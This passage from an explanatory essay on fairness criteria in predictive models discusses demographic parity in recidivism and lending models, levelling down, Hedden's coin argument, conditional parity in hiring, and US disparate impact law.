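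They then searched for a model that satisfied parity. The model they found was 52.5% accurate for Black people and 78.2% accurate for others, compared with 76.0% and 81.9% for the ordinary model. The records don't include rearrests, so these figures measure agreement with COMPAS's own ratings. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai used follow-up data to test against rearrest within two years. The results for 1,244 people were as follows.

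| | Black people, ordinary model | Black people, parity model | Others, ordinary model | Others, parity model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rearrested and rated high risk | 155 | 12 | 55 | 8 |
| Rearrested but rated low risk | 107 | 250 | 124 | 171 |
| Not rearrested but rated high risk | 63 | 2 | 27 | 1 |
| Not rearrested and rated low risk | 296 | 357 | 417 | 443 |
| Share rated high risk | 35% | 2% | 13% | 1% |

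The parity model achieved nearly equal rates by rating almost everyone low risk, which biased arrests do not justify. If police arrest Black people too readily, some of the 250 rearrested Black people whom the model rated low risk may have been low risk, but that does not explain why it gave the same rating to 171 of the 179 rearrested people in the other group. In practice, using this model comes close to ending automated risk predictions in criminal justice, which the article also suggests.

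Equal rates at a higher level could still be right if the groups reoffend equally often. In this sample, police rearrested 42% of Black people and 29% of others. If every arrest was justified and the groups reoffended equally often, police must have caught Black reoffenders about 1.5 times as often as other reoffenders. The marijuana figures make such a ratio plausible for drug offences. For violent crime, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai rely partly on studies that adjust for poverty and neighbourhood conditions. Those adjustments may explain why rates differ, but they do not show that the unadjusted rates, which matter for predicting risk, are equal. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai acknowledge that a fairness constraint could overcorrect.

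A parity model that loses less accuracy may exist. The article cites legal research by Black and colleagues, who argue that developers can almost always find several equally accurate models for the same task, some with smaller disparities. Zhao and Gordon's bound does not rule one out here. Under parity, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the gap in rearrest rates, which is about 13 points, and the ordinary model's error rates of 27% and 24% add up to about 52. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai did not find such a model, though.

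Their second experiment, which aimed at equalized odds, supports their case better. The adjusted model wrongly rated 39 people high risk, compared with 141 for the ordinary model, but it rated 261 rearrested people low risk, compared with 151. Overall accuracy was almost unchanged, at 76%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how a court weighs wrongly rating someone high risk against rating someone low risk who is later rearrested.

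The article also summarizes earlier work on mortgages by Zou and Khern-am-nuai. Adjusting a model towards parity reduced the gap in approval rates from 17.4 points to 1.5. Approvals rose for both groups, from 4,722 to 12,494 for Black applicants and from 148,611 to 157,679 for others. Accuracy fell by almost 15 points for Black applicants and 2 points for others. Here too the measure of accuracy is doubtful, because the model learned from lenders' past decisions. An "error" could be a loan that the borrower would have repaid or one they would have defaulted on.

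The argument also applies in other fields where officials or doctors shape the records, such as welfare investigations and diagnoses of postpartum depression. It does not apply to the diabetes survey, where laboratory tests measured the outcome. Biased records can also make parity look less harmful than it is. In the hypothetical depression example, the group with fewer recorded cases had more illness, so equal rates would still give it too little help.

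### Levelling down and the coin example

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell object in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) that many fairness methods reach equality by "levelling down", which means making every group worse off or bringing the better-served group down to the level of the worst-served. This happens because helping one group and harming the other count equally under a criterion that measures only the gap between them. They find that researchers do not currently do the measurement and analysis needed to justify such losses, and propose assessing harms directly.

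The objection rules out some ways of reaching parity, but not all. In the hospital example, a low shared rate leaves ill people in the first group undetected without benefiting anyone in the second. A high shared rate finds every ill person but leads to needless tests. Both policies satisfy parity, so an organisation that adopts parity also has to decide which group's rate should change.

Lower accuracy does not always leave a group worse off, so a drop in accuracy for every group is not always levelling down. The parity model for criminal justice was less accurate for both groups, but it wrongly rated only 2 Black people and 1 other person high risk, instead of 63 and 27. Defendants in both groups gained, and any loss fell on people who might become victims of crime.

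The philosopher Brian Hedden argued in 2021 that unequal rates are not unfair in themselves. He imagined people in two rooms who each hold a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads. A predictor reads each label and predicts heads if the chance is above one half. If one room contains more coins biased towards heads, the predictor will predict heads for more people in that room. It still judges each person by the exact chance on their own coin, so it does not seem to wrong anyone. Hedden concluded that parity and most other statistical criteria cannot be necessary for a fair prediction.

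Viganò, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi replied in *People Are Not Coins* (2022) that a person's true risk is unknown, so a risk model estimates it from what happened to similar people. They consider this morally different from a prediction based on the person alone, so a criterion that is unnecessary for coins may still matter for people.

The reply weakens Hedden's general conclusion, but it does not show that rates should be equal. A better diabetes test would make screening more like the coin example, but it would still select more people from the group with more diabetes. Hedden's argument is also limited, because it covers only the fairness of predictions. A city that predicted lung disease perfectly could still owe compensation to people it had housed beside a smelter.

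### Conditional demographic parity as a middle position

Conditional demographic parity allows some differences in selection rates and forbids others. Write L for a characteristic that may legitimately affect the decision. The criterion holds when, for every value l of that characteristic,

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, L = l) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b, L = l).

If L contains no characteristics, this is plain demographic parity. As an organisation adds characteristics to L, it permits more of the overall gap. If L included everything the system uses to make a decision, any system that applied the same rule to everyone would pass.

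The choice of L therefore determines how much the criterion requires. *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning* (2017) accepts differences that other characteristics justify, as long as those characteristics are not merely stand-ins for the protected group. This rules out a postcode used as a substitute for race, but many characteristics carry useful information and also reflect a group's history.

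Shortlisting by internship shows the difficulty. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for a job. In the first group, 400 have done an internship, compared with 200 in the second. The employer shortlists half of the applicants with an internship and a tenth of those without one.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with an internship | 400 | 200 |
| Shortlisted from these | 200 | 100 |
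| Applicants without an internship | 600 | 800 |
| Shortlisted from these | 60 | 80 |
| Overall selection rate | 26% | 18% |

The employer satisfies parity conditional on internships but not plain parity. Someone who thinks internships teach necessary skills will accept the 8-point gap, while someone who sees them as a sign of family money will not. The two could agree on every number in the table, and even on how well interns perform, and still disagree about whether an employer may reward an advantage that the second group could not afford.

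The worldviews help to classify such disputes. If internships do not improve performance, the dispute is about measurement, and data on past employees can help to answer it. If they do, the remaining disagreement is about justice. Age raises less difficulty in medical screening, since older people are at higher risk and benefit from the additional tests. Poverty is a more difficult case in child protection, because comparing people within income groups can hide unequal treatment.

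### US law on unequal rates

American employment law would require this employer to justify its use of internships if a worker challenged the gap, but it does not require employers to justify equal rates. The second group's selection rate is 0.69 times the first's. Under federal guidelines from 1978, agencies generally regard a ratio below four fifths between groups defined by race, sex or ethnicity as evidence of "adverse impact". Foulds and Pan explain that, under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, such a finding shifts the burden of proof to the employer. The employer could then defend the practice by showing, for instance, that former interns do the job better.

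Under the four-fifths rule, employers thus have to give reasons for unequal rates. According to Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, a similar doctrine covers housing and lending, where a business necessity can justify a disparity. Hertweck and colleagues, however, cite research on some vendors of hiring algorithms who treat the threshold as a hard constraint, so their products keep the ratio above 0.8 whatever the reason for a difference.

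The law also restricts how employers reach equal rates. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had discarded the results of a job-related test because scores differed by race. Yeom and Tschantz use the case to show that the ban on intentional discrimination can override concern about unequal effects. Since 1991, Title VII has also forbidden employers to use different cut-off scores by race or sex on employment tests, which rules out the most direct way to reach parity. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai rely on the legal scholar Deborah Hellman's argument that developers may still use race to choose a model's other features.

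The federal government has since retreated from enforcing disparate impact rules. In April 2025, President Trump told agencies in Executive Order 14281 to give such enforcement low priority. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact provisions from its regulations for organisations that receive federal money. Neither step changed Title VII, because Congress wrote disparate impact into that law in 1991 and only Congress can remove it. An employer with a ratio of 0.69 therefore had less reason to fear a federal investigation, but workers could still sue, and the employer might then have to defend the gap in court.
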